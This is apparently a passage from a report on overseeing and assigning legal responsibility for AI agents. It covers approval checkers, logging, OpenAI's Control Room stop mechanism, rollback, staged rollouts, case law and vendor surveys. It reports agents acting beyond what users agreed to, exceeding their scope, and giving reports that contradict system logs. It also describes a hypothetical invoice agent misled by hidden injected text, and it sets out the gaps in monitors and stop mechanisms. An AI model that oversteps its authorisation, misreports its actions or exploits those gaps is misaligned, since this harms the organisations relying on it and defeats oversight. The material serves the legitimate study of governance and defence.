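The reasoning step makes auto mode far less annoying, but it lets through more of the actions that should be blocked. A company might prefer a different balance for sensitive work. If these rates applied to its 6,000 daily requests and it sent each blocked action to a person, the full process would produce about 24 false alarms a day and the quick check alone about 510. At a minute each, reviewing the 510 would take eight and a half hours, which one or two people could manage. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

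In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Such mistakes are hard to fix with a longer list of dangerous commands, because the same command would be fine if the user had asked for it.

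According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), many more than the human testers did. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943. However, those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like a reasonable next step. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their work.

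Gekker and colleagues object to relying on agents as reviewers. Organisations often require two people to authorise a sensitive action because they know different things and tend to make different mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may share the same blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool both. For example, if two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% (10% × 10%). If the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first one misses, both will miss 8%, so the second adds little.

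Anthropic's design deals with part of this problem by giving the checking model only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, without the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A malicious web page that has misled the agent therefore can't influence the checker directly, and neither can a plausible excuse from the agent. But the restriction removes useful evidence too. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or guessed it. The restriction also doesn't help with flaws that both models acquired in training, since both are Claude models.

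Inside a sub-agent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asks for looks as if the user authorised it. Auto mode therefore also checks a task when the main agent hands it over, while the checker can still compare it with the user's request.

Gekker and colleagues prefer human review, limits enforced by hardware, or mathematical proof as the main safeguard, because these are less likely to fail when the agent does. That is a good argument for hard limits but a weaker one for human review, since an independent reviewer who approves 86% of dangerous commands offers little protection. It would be sensible for fixed rules to stop whatever the company can define in advance, a model to screen the rest, and people to spend their time on a small number of serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes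 changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who follows a similar rule, using auto mode for all his coding but returning to manual review for work that affects other teams.

### Logs and alerts

Monitoring is needed to catch what approval misses, and it starts with a record of what the agent did. IMDA advises organisations to decide what the logs are for and to prioritise high-risk actions such as payments and database changes. It recommends recording what the user asked, which tools the agent called and how the model reasoned. If a payment goes to the wrong supplier, these records together can show whether the user named the wrong company, the model misread the request or the tool looked up the wrong account.

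The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend recording changes to the agent's permissions and its use of memory. They warn that the logs become very large and repetitive, and that some tools act outside the monitored area. For instance, an agent might call an outside translation service, and the log would show the request but not what the service did with the text.

As in testing, people can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and the agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs from independent sources. If an agent reports sending one email but the mail server recorded three, the discrepancy should trigger an alert.

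IMDA describes three ways to generate alerts. Fixed thresholds respond to defined events, such as an attempt to open a forbidden file or too many calls to the same tool within a set time. Statistical methods flag behaviour that differs from the agent's normal pattern. Other agents can watch for inconsistencies. Fixed thresholds are the easiest to test and explain, but an attacker who makes one fraudulent payment a day may never reach them. Statistical methods might flag the payments because the recipient is new, but they would also flag payments to a genuine new supplier.

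Each alert needs a response chosen in advance. Under IMDA's guidance, a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may pause the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic failure calls for shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is often better than stopping the agent completely. For example, a refund agent that loses its payment tool can still answer questions about deliveries.

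The agent must also be unable to erase the log, and IMDA says nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. Since agents should not be able to write to the logs, the harness or the tools have to make the entries. Terminal 3 goes further with its payroll agent, recording every step and every blocked action in a ledger that lets an auditor detect later changes. The auditor still can't use the ledger to find an action that no software recorded. Permanent logs also collect customers' messages and personal data in one place. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring among the problems that still need research.

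### Stopping an agent

OpenAI published an account in November 2026 of a system that stops models in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it tracks every research job that uses a model to produce output, including agents at work in training and testing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains the steps:

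1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models in research jobs. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or have the job paused.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permission decisions so that the software doesn't have to look them up every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the service returns. This can interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but it prevents anyone from removing a model's restrictions by disabling Control Room.

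The stop is a system-level control because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to act. If a problem goes unnoticed for ten minutes, the agent has had more than ten and a half minutes to act. Even within the 35 seconds, an agent that calls two tools a second could make 70 more calls. Cutting off the model's output wouldn't necessarily end a program the agent had already started, or recall an email it had sent. The figures are OpenAI's own and apply to its research systems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services use a different technical set-up with separate emergency measures.

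OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups such controls with sandboxing, monitoring and training models to behave as intended. A company that buys an agent can apply the same design to the parts it controls, though it can't install a switch inside its vendor's computers. The company could route every tool call through a gateway that checks whether the agent still has permission, and refuse all calls if the gateway fails. Cancelling the agent's credentials would be a second way to stop it.

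### Restoring the system and the work

After stopping an agent, the deployer has to repair both the agent and whatever it changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that operators can return to one that worked. The saved version should include the agent's memory as well as its model, prompt and tools. Otherwise, an instruction that an attacker planted in its memory could still be there when the agent restarts.

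To undo an agent's work, staff need a record of each change and the value it replaced. If an agent has altered 400 supplier addresses, staff can restore the old ones from this record, but they also need to find any invoices sent to the wrong address in the meantime. The longer the agent runs before someone stops it, the more other work depends on its mistakes.

The business also has to keep running while the agent is off. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do work that agents have taken over, and that new employees may never learn it if agents do the entry-level tasks. It advises organisations to identify the core skills for each job and keep people practised in them. A company can test whether staff still have these skills by switching off an agent for a day and having them do its work. If they can't, managers will hesitate to stop the agent in an emergency.

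### GovTech's two-phase rollout

A gradual rollout limits how much an organisation has to repair if an agent goes wrong. IMDA suggests restricting an early release by limiting who can use the agent, which tools it can use, or which systems it can reach. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the public sector, applied all three limits to its coding agents. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, after testing them for common failures and attacks, and added Claude Code in April 2026.

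| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | GovTech employees only | Developers in other government agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
| **MCP connections** | None; only the agents' built-in functions | Approved servers only, for GovTech's developers first and the rest of government later |
| **Systems** | Not critical infrastructure, and with lower levels of data access | Not specified |

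During the first phase, GovTech prepared for the second by starting to set up central logging and monitoring, and by trying out a way for developers to connect to approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox. Red teams tested these protections. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA described it in mid-2026. The first approved connection was to be Figma, a design tool. Others, such as the code-hosting service GitLab, were to follow depending on demand and risk.

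Barring MCP at first was a strong limit because it excluded a whole class of outside tools without anyone having to assess each one. GovTech also lifts the limit carefully, giving the new connections to its own developers, who have used the agents longest, before other agencies. If something goes wrong, GovTech will have a better idea of whether the new users or the new tools caused it.

Experience in the first phase also led GovTech to ask people for fewer approvals. Users can now choose a sandbox built into the operating system, where the agent may run some commands without asking. GovTech also replaced a complicated local set-up for MCP with the coding tools' own sandboxes and, where available, a gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare. Both changes make the agents easier to use, and replacing approvals with a sandbox is reasonable because reviewers rarely notice danger. However,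 the phase-two set-up differs from the one GovTech first tried, so it needs its own tests.

IMDA does not report how many developers took part, what incidents occurred or what results GovTech required before it moved to phase two. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. A deployer should set the conditions for moving to the next phase before the first begins, because otherwise it may move ahead out of enthusiasm for the product. For example, it could require that reviewers catch at least 80% of planted requests and that staff have restored the system successfully in a drill.

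### Reviewing changes after launch

A rollout shows how one version of an agent behaves with one set of tools, so the deployer may have to go back to a smaller group of users when the model or a tool changes. IMDA also counts degraded performance as a reason for a review. Monitoring can reveal unannounced changes. For example, if the override rate for an invoice agent rises from 2% to 6% in a week, its vendor may have updated the model.

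Small changes can have large effects when agents depend on each other. If one agent starts writing dates with the month first, another could pay invoices on the wrong day, even though each would pass a test on its own. IMDA recommends version control for this reason, since staff are much more likely to be able to explain a failure if they can see what changed before it.

A vendor can also change how an agent is supervised. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including its Team plan for businesses. Anthropic says this did not affect defaults that administrators had already set. If a company on the Team plan relied on the original default, and its risk assessment assumed that a person would approve each shell command, a model could have been approving them instead. The model may well be the better reviewer, but the assessment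 would no longer describe the system the company was using. Administrators can prevent this by fixing the approval mode in the organisation's own settings and carrying out a full review whenever it changes.

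## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Suppose a vendor changes an agent's approval mode, no administrator notices, and the agent then deletes a customer's records. The vendor can say it disclosed the change in its release notes, the administrator can blame the engineer who started the job, and the engineer can blame the agent. Being responsible can mean having to prevent such a failure, or having to answer for it afterwards by explaining it, repairing the damage or paying compensation. Many people can share the work of preventing a failure, but the customer needs to know whom to claim against.

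### Dividing the work inside an organisation

IMDA illustrates the internal division with four groups and leaves organisations to adapt it to their own structure.

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Leaders, such as directors and department heads | Set the goals for using agents, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalating problems |
| Product teams | Design, test, roll out and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
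| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline guardrails and secure templates, model threats and run red-team tests |
| Users | Follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults promptly |

A duty is useful only if its holder can do something about the failure. A director can forbid agents to make payments, but may not know that a product team has connected a payment tool. A user can report a fault but usually can't withdraw the agent's access. The duties on the list don't include deciding when to shut an agent down, so an organisation has to give somebody that power separately.

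PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, contributed a more specific example to IMDA's framework, in which four parties are responsible for what an agent system produces. The system uses three agents, working mostly in sequence, to draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. Users choose the sections, and the agents retrieve source material and write a draft in seconds, following templates that PwC keeps up to date.

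| Party | What it answers for | What limits its power |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Whether the use is appropriate and has proper human oversight | Depends on others to explain the technical risks |
| Technology Risk Management Team | Assessing risks and advising on tools, access rights and data sources | Advises, with no stated right to block a launch |
| AI Factory, the development team | Prompts, choice of model, guardrails, monitoring and updates | Can detect a change in an outside developer's model but may be unable to prevent it |
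| End users and subject specialists | Reviewing, correcting and approving each draft | See the draft, but not necessarily what the agents failed to find |

Making AI Factory responsible for updates is sensible because it has the power to carry out that duty, whereas a consultant who reads the finished draft cannot know that the model behind it changed last week. Reviewers have the harder duty of checking that a draft is accurate, complete and consistent with PwC's methods. They can compare a doubtful figure with its source, but to find a missing document they may have to repeat the research that the system was meant to save them. A list of the documents that the agents searched and rejected would make this duty more realistic.

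The drafts also stay inside the firm until a person approves them. If the agents could send reports to clients, someone would also have to be responsible for the email tool and its permissions. IMDA doesn't report how the division of responsibility has worked when a draft contained a serious mistake.

Responsibility is hardest to trace when several agents contribute to one decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment error produced by a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a narrow job. The logs are fragmented, and investigators can't tell which component or design choice caused the error. Identity records that link each action to an agent and a user would help, but investigators might still find that no single component failed. An organisation that assigns responsibility only by component would then have nobody accountable for the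 payment. PwC's use case owner avoids this problem by remaining accountable for the whole application. The agencies also advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

### What each supplier can see and control

Most deployers buy at least part of their agent from somebody else. IMDA divides the supply chain into model developers, platform providers, system providers (who build the finished agent), tool providers, deployers and users. One company can have several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer.

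| Party | What it typically controls | What it typically can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model learns to treat instructions and resist attacks | The deployer's business rules and permissions |
| Platform provider | The service on which the agent is built or runs | Whether a particular payment is genuine |
| System provider | The agent's prompts, harness and default settings | Which customers and suppliers the deployer trusts |
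| Tool provider | What a tool does and what it returns | Why the agent called it |
| Deployer | The agent's tasks, data access and approval rules | How the developer trained the model, or the vendor's hidden prompts |
| User | The request, and sometimes the approval | Most of what happens between request and result |

The Frontier Model Forum also includes third parties that an agent deals with, such as online merchants, which may be able to detect how much authority the agent has. A merchant that receives an order for 500 laptops could check whether the buyer's agent has permission to spend that much.

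Contracts have to cover the gaps between these parties. IMDA tells deployers to look at the terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the terms leave too much risk. For an agent, useful terms would include:

- notice before the vendor changes the model, the tools or the approval defaults
- access to logs of tool calls, and help in investigating an incident
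- a deadline for reporting security breaches
- limits on how the vendor stores and reuses the deployer's data
- a liability cap that bears some relation to the damage the agent could do

A vendor can guarantee that the payment tool rejects amounts above a set limit, or that it keeps logs for a year, and the deployer can check both. Such guarantees give the deployer much more to rely on in a dispute than a promise of "industry-leading security". A vendor can't honestly guarantee that its agent will resist every prompt injection.

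Some vendors reveal little about what information their agents have, what the agents infer from conversations or where they store data. IMDA suggests asking for disclosures and then examining the product's technical features, such as limited-scope access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and records of what each agent opened. If a product lacks these, the deployer can choose another vendor, build the agent itself, or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A company that must use a particular vendor and has no engineers has only the last option, so a small firm may have to manage an opaque agent mainly by limiting what it is used for.

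### Shared responsibility and the problem of blame

Under the Frontier Model Forum's "shared responsibility" approach, each party secures the parts of the system it controls. That works for prevention, since nobody can secure a part they don't control. But the Forum mostly describes what each party "can" do, and gives no rule for who should bear the loss if every party does those things and an attack still succeeds.

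The objection to sharing responsibility is that every party may have a true excuse. The developer may have trained the model to resist attacks, the vendor may have offered a safer setting, the deployer may have relied on the vendor's advice and the user may have trusted the default. IMDA also recognises that involving several parties can diffuse accountability, but it insists that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. An injured customer then knows whom to pursue first, and the deployer, which knows its suppliers and holds the contracts, can try to recover from them any compensation it pays.

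This puts a heavy burden on deployers that cannot retrain a model or inspect a vendor's servers. If deployers always pay, developers also have less financial reason to make their models safer. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly doubts that making end users responsible for governance will always be workable, so the burden may fall on suppliers, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

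The fairest arrangement is for the deployer to be responsible to people outside the organisation for what the agent does, and for each supplier to be responsible to the deployer for the parts it controls. This depends on contracts that leave the deployer with a claim against suppliers that is worth pursuing, which a small company accepting standard terms may not get.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, on this subject. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights,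 and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five proven and awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

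Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

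The decision carries limited weight. It came from a small-claims tribunal, which Business Law Today points out is not a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also presented a weak case. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it never produced, so the tribunal didn't decide whether well-drafted terms could protect a deployer. The chatbot only made a false statement, whereas an agent that cancels a flight or moves money raises further problems, such as whether the company must honour what the agent did.

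### Civil liability in England

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led expert group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, tried to make up for the shortage of cases by publishing a legal statement on how existing law applies to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that the people responsible did not cause deliberately. Courts are free to disagree with it, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be influential.

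In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker summarises the statement as a member of the expert group that supported it. Between companies in a supply chain, the contract usually determines who pays. Without a contract, the main route is a negligence claim, which requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm as a result. Careless users of AI and developers of narrow-purpose applications are likely to be liable. The developer of a general-purpose model is much less likely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test properly.

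According to the statement, it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Deployers therefore can't count on an agent's independence to protect them from liability. According to Pinsent Masons, the statement describes liability for a bad actor's misuse, such as an outsider's attack, as unlikely unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the company had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it.

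Whittaker reports that a professional could also be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. An accounting firm that followed the cyber security agencies' advice and kept agents away from all sensitive work would be legally safe today, but might not be if most of its competitors used agents to catch errors in accounts.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

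Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred an argument like the one the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the original developer of a model, vendors that adapt it and deployers that only use it.

Under California's rule, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that somebody else was at fault, so they are not automatically liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee presented the rule alongside the state's general principle that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A deployer could still win by showing that it tested the agent carefully and that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as "narrow but targeted", which is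 fair, because it removes one defence and leaves what the injured person has to prove largely unchanged.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act covers deployers based in the EU, but most of its specific duties for them apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. As passed in 2024, Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that starts using an ordinary office agent for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, can also take on the heavier duties of a provider under Article 25.

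These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

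The European Union's rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Disputes could arise over what counts as a significant change to an agent, since a vendor may replace the model several times a year and regard each change as minor.

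Two other amendments matter to deployers. The European Union weakened employers' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires them only to take measures to support staff learning. It also added fines for breaches of Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. This gives providers a legal reason to demand disclosures that they might otherwise have to bargain for.

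The AI Act is mainly a set of safety rules enforced by regulators, so breaking it doesn't by itself determine who must compensate a victim. The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but scrapped it, as the law firm Ashurst notes.

### Guidance from British regulators

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. If a shop's refund agent ignores customers' statutory rights, the shop can't send those customers to the vendor. The shop could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

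The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before launch, have someone with suitable experience review its decisions regularly, and correct problems quickly. Its guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is.

Data protection law is harder to apply. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. In its January 2026 report, the ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, but lists the division between controllers and processors as a new difficulty. For example, a company might ask a vendor's agent to arrange a conference, and the agent might collect delegates' dietary and medical needs from old emails without being asked to. The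 company didn't choose this use, and the vendor may not know about it. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance, so it leaves such cases open.

Financial regulation is less developed on this point. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes British policymakers, including those behind a review for the Financial Conduct Authority, as still working out how existing rules will work once firms' systems act as well as advise.

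### How far the law of agency applies

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Contracts that the agent makes within their authority normally bind the principal. A related rule, vicarious liability, makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The CMA's comparison of AI agents with employees could suggest that both rules apply to AI agents.

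The comparison fails for vicarious liability in English law. Whittaker reports the statement's reasoning that an AI is not a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong for which someone else is vicariously liable. An employer can be vicariously liable only if a human employee misused the AI. This is compatible with the CMA's position, which concerns a business's own duties under consumer law, but the two lead to different results. If a human clerk carelessly gives a business customer the wrong advice, the customer has to prove only the clerk's carelessness. If an AI agent gives the wrong advice, the customer has to show that the company or one of its staff was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent, unless a contract or statute provides another route.

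Contracts made by AI agents are less certain. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100. By analogy with a human agent, the company might have to accept the chairs if it had led the seller to believe that the agent could place such orders. The taskforce's statement does not settle this, because it leaves out legal issues about how AI forms contracts. In *When chatbots mislead*, Young (2026) sees a similar difficulty in the law on false statements, whose traditional principles depend on human intention and agency.

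*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers the more radical option of giving AI its own legal personality. Victims could then sue the AI itself, but they could collect damages from it only if it had money or insurance. The change could also let companies argue that the AI was responsible for the harm, a defence that California has ruled out.

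### Who answers for a false invoice

A hypothetical case shows how these duties fit together. An English wholesaler buys an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and schedules payments. The vendor built it on another company's model and added a third company's document reader. An attacker breaks into a supplier's email account and sends a delivery note and a £48,000 invoice for goods that never existed. Hidden text in the delivery note states that the finance director has approved the invoice and that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent pays the invoice, and the money is lost.

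| Party | What it could have done | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not committed the fraud | Liable, but hard to find |
| Model developer | Trained the model to resist hidden instructions more often | Unlikely to be liable for an attacker's misuse of a general-purpose model |
| Document reader's provider | Flagged or removed hidden text | Depends on what it promised the vendor |
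| Agent vendor | Required a check of new bank accounts by default and warned customers about injection | Depends first on its contract with the wholesaler |
| Wholesaler | Limited payments and allowed them only to accounts that staff had verified | Bears the loss unless it can recover it from someone else |

At the wholesaler, the finance director had allowed the agent to pay invoices unattended. The product team had switched off approval for new bank accounts because it delayed payments. The security team had tested the agent with hostile emails but not with hostile attachments. An accounts clerk was the agent's official "user" but was not asked to approve the payment. Blaming the clerk would be pointless, since the clerk had no chance to stop it. The product team could most directly have prevented the payment, and the finance director had accepted the risk of letting the agent pay unattended.

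The wholesaler's best claim is against the vendor. If the vendor had promised that the agent would verify new accounts, the wholesaler could sue for breach of contract. Without such a promise, it would probably have to argue negligence, where the taskforce's two principles support opposite sides. The vendor would blame a bad actor's misuse. The wholesaler would reply that the agent had acted autonomously, that false documents are an obvious danger for an invoice agent, and that the vendor could have prevented this one from working. Few such cases have been decided, so it is hard to predict which argument would succeed. A claim against the model developer would be weaker, because English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had assumed responsibility towards the claimant.

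The wholesaler's own conduct could also reduce its damages. Pinsent Masons quotes the statement's view that a court may reduce damages if the injured party ignored instructions or warnings, or failed to intervene when errors first appeared. If the vendor had warned customers to keep the account check on and a court put half the blame on the wholesaler, the wholesaler would recover £24,000. In California, the vendor couldn't argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still present evidence of the wholesaler's fault.

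Most of the new rules would not help the wholesaler, because the CMA's guidance protects consumers and paying a company's invoices is not normally a high-risk use under the AI Act. The outcome would depend mainly on the contract. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees of £20,000, the wholesaler would lose at least £28,000 even if it won its claim, unless a court found the cap unreasonable. The wholesaler could have compared the cap with the largest sum the agent could wrongly pay before anyone noticed, and then lowered the payment limit, negotiated a higher cap or insured the difference.

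## What organisations do in practice and what incidents show

The wholesaler in the invoice case let its agent make payments unattended and switched off a check that slowed them. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many real organisations take similar shortcuts, but most of these surveys come from companies that sell the missing controls, and their questions often measure less than the headlines claim. Public accounts of incidents show more concretely how agents do damage, but they don't show how often it happens.

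### What the 70% figure measures

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 70% said they now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The summary published with the article states the first figure more strongly, saying that 70% "let agents act without human sign-off". The survey question was about changes in approval requirements, so a company that had stopped approving password resets could truthfully answer yes even if it still approved every payment. A company might have to answer no if its agents had already been working unattended for two years. The 70% figure therefore indicates that most organisations are loosening approval requirements, but it doesn't measure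 how much work agents now do unsupervised.

The 49% figure also depends on the question's wording. When asked more generally about visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 84% of respondents said they had it. "Every action" is a demanding standard. A company with full logs for nine agents and none for a tenth would fail it, though an investigator might need to trace that tenth agent.

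*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey across 10 markets, in which 76% of respondents' organisations had had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. Illumio, which commissioned the survey, sells microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others.

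| Issue or warning sign | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| AI made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed | 35% |
| An agent or tool connected to systems without security approval | 26% |
| AI accessed data it should not have reached | 24% |
| AI produced or triggered an unauthorised action | 24% |

The most common item is bad advice, which somebody may have spotted and rejected, so the 76% is not a breach rate. The other three rows are more worrying because in each case the software had access that nobody meant it to have or use.

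Some respondents were also comfortable giving AI powerful permissions without supervision, with 29% willing to let it deploy code changes and 26% willing to let it grant or revoke access. Dayos, by contrast, keeps its help-desk agent away from both production deployments and permission changes. In the same survey, 56% said they would accept more cyber risk than a year earlier, and 47% of that group allowed autonomous actions in live systems. They make up about 26% of the whole sample, not counting any organisations outside the group that do the same.

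In the survey, 25% of respondents named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls for AI. Respondents could choose only two controls, so many of the others may also keep such lists. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to tighten its access later but rarely do.

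Illumio sells network segmentation, so it benefits if readers conclude that they should restrict access. However, not every result favours its product, as only 27% of respondents said that frontier AI had made segmentation more important.

### Surveys of particular controls

Other vendors have asked about narrower subjects. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that the research firm EMA questioned 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for agents and for the interfaces that programs use to call each other. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a study by Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* discloses that Aembit, which sells access management for software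 and agents, commissioned a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. AAP published results from Rubrik, a backup and recovery company.

| Control | What respondents reported | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | 94% are confident that their agents don't have more access than they need; 33% enforce this | Cequence |
| Permission review | 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 have completed one | Syskit |
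| Separate identities | 68% can't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's | Aembit |
| Recovery | 30% have robust, fully tested rollback; 43% say their recovery processes don't cover every agent or type of incident | Rubrik |

Each sponsor's survey found a shortage of what the sponsor sells. The figures may still be right, but a vendor has little reason to publish a survey showing that customers are doing well. It also helps to check who the percentages describe, because ITPro's headline attributes the 68% to workers, whereas Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) gives it as a share of organisations.

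The gap between 94% and 33% is the most useful result in the table because the same people gave both answers. It suggests that security leaders' confidence is poor evidence about their agents' permissions. Cequence's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* also concludes that standing permissions and delayed authorisation checks are driving the risk from agents, but a survey of opinions can't establish that. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, a finding that appears to come from the same EMA survey. Acting out of scope could mean anything from opening one unnecessary file to wiping a database.

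Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that a human verifies 69% of agents' decisions. This is compatible with Illumio's 70%, because Dynatrace counts decisions and Illumio counts organisations. A company can verify most decisions and still have dropped approval for a few that required it last year. Verification may also happen after the action, when it's too late to stop a payment. A person can also look at a dangerous request and approve it, as the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment showed.

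*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, in which 95% of companies reported insider risk from agents. The number is very high because the definition is broad enough that almost any agent with a password could count as an insider risk. The survey's average time for detection and response, 15 hours, is more helpful, because an attacker could easily use up a refund agent's daily limit in that time.

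Adoption figures are equally imprecise. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) counts companies among the 500 largest in the US by revenue. A company that uses a single agent to summarise meetings would count the same as one that has automated its accounts department.

### Amazon's interviews with executives

*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, spent nine months interviewing 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries for a report called *Reimagine 2026*. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviews were confidential, which may have made the executives franker. They provide explanations and examples but no adoption rates, because AWS did not draw a representative sample.

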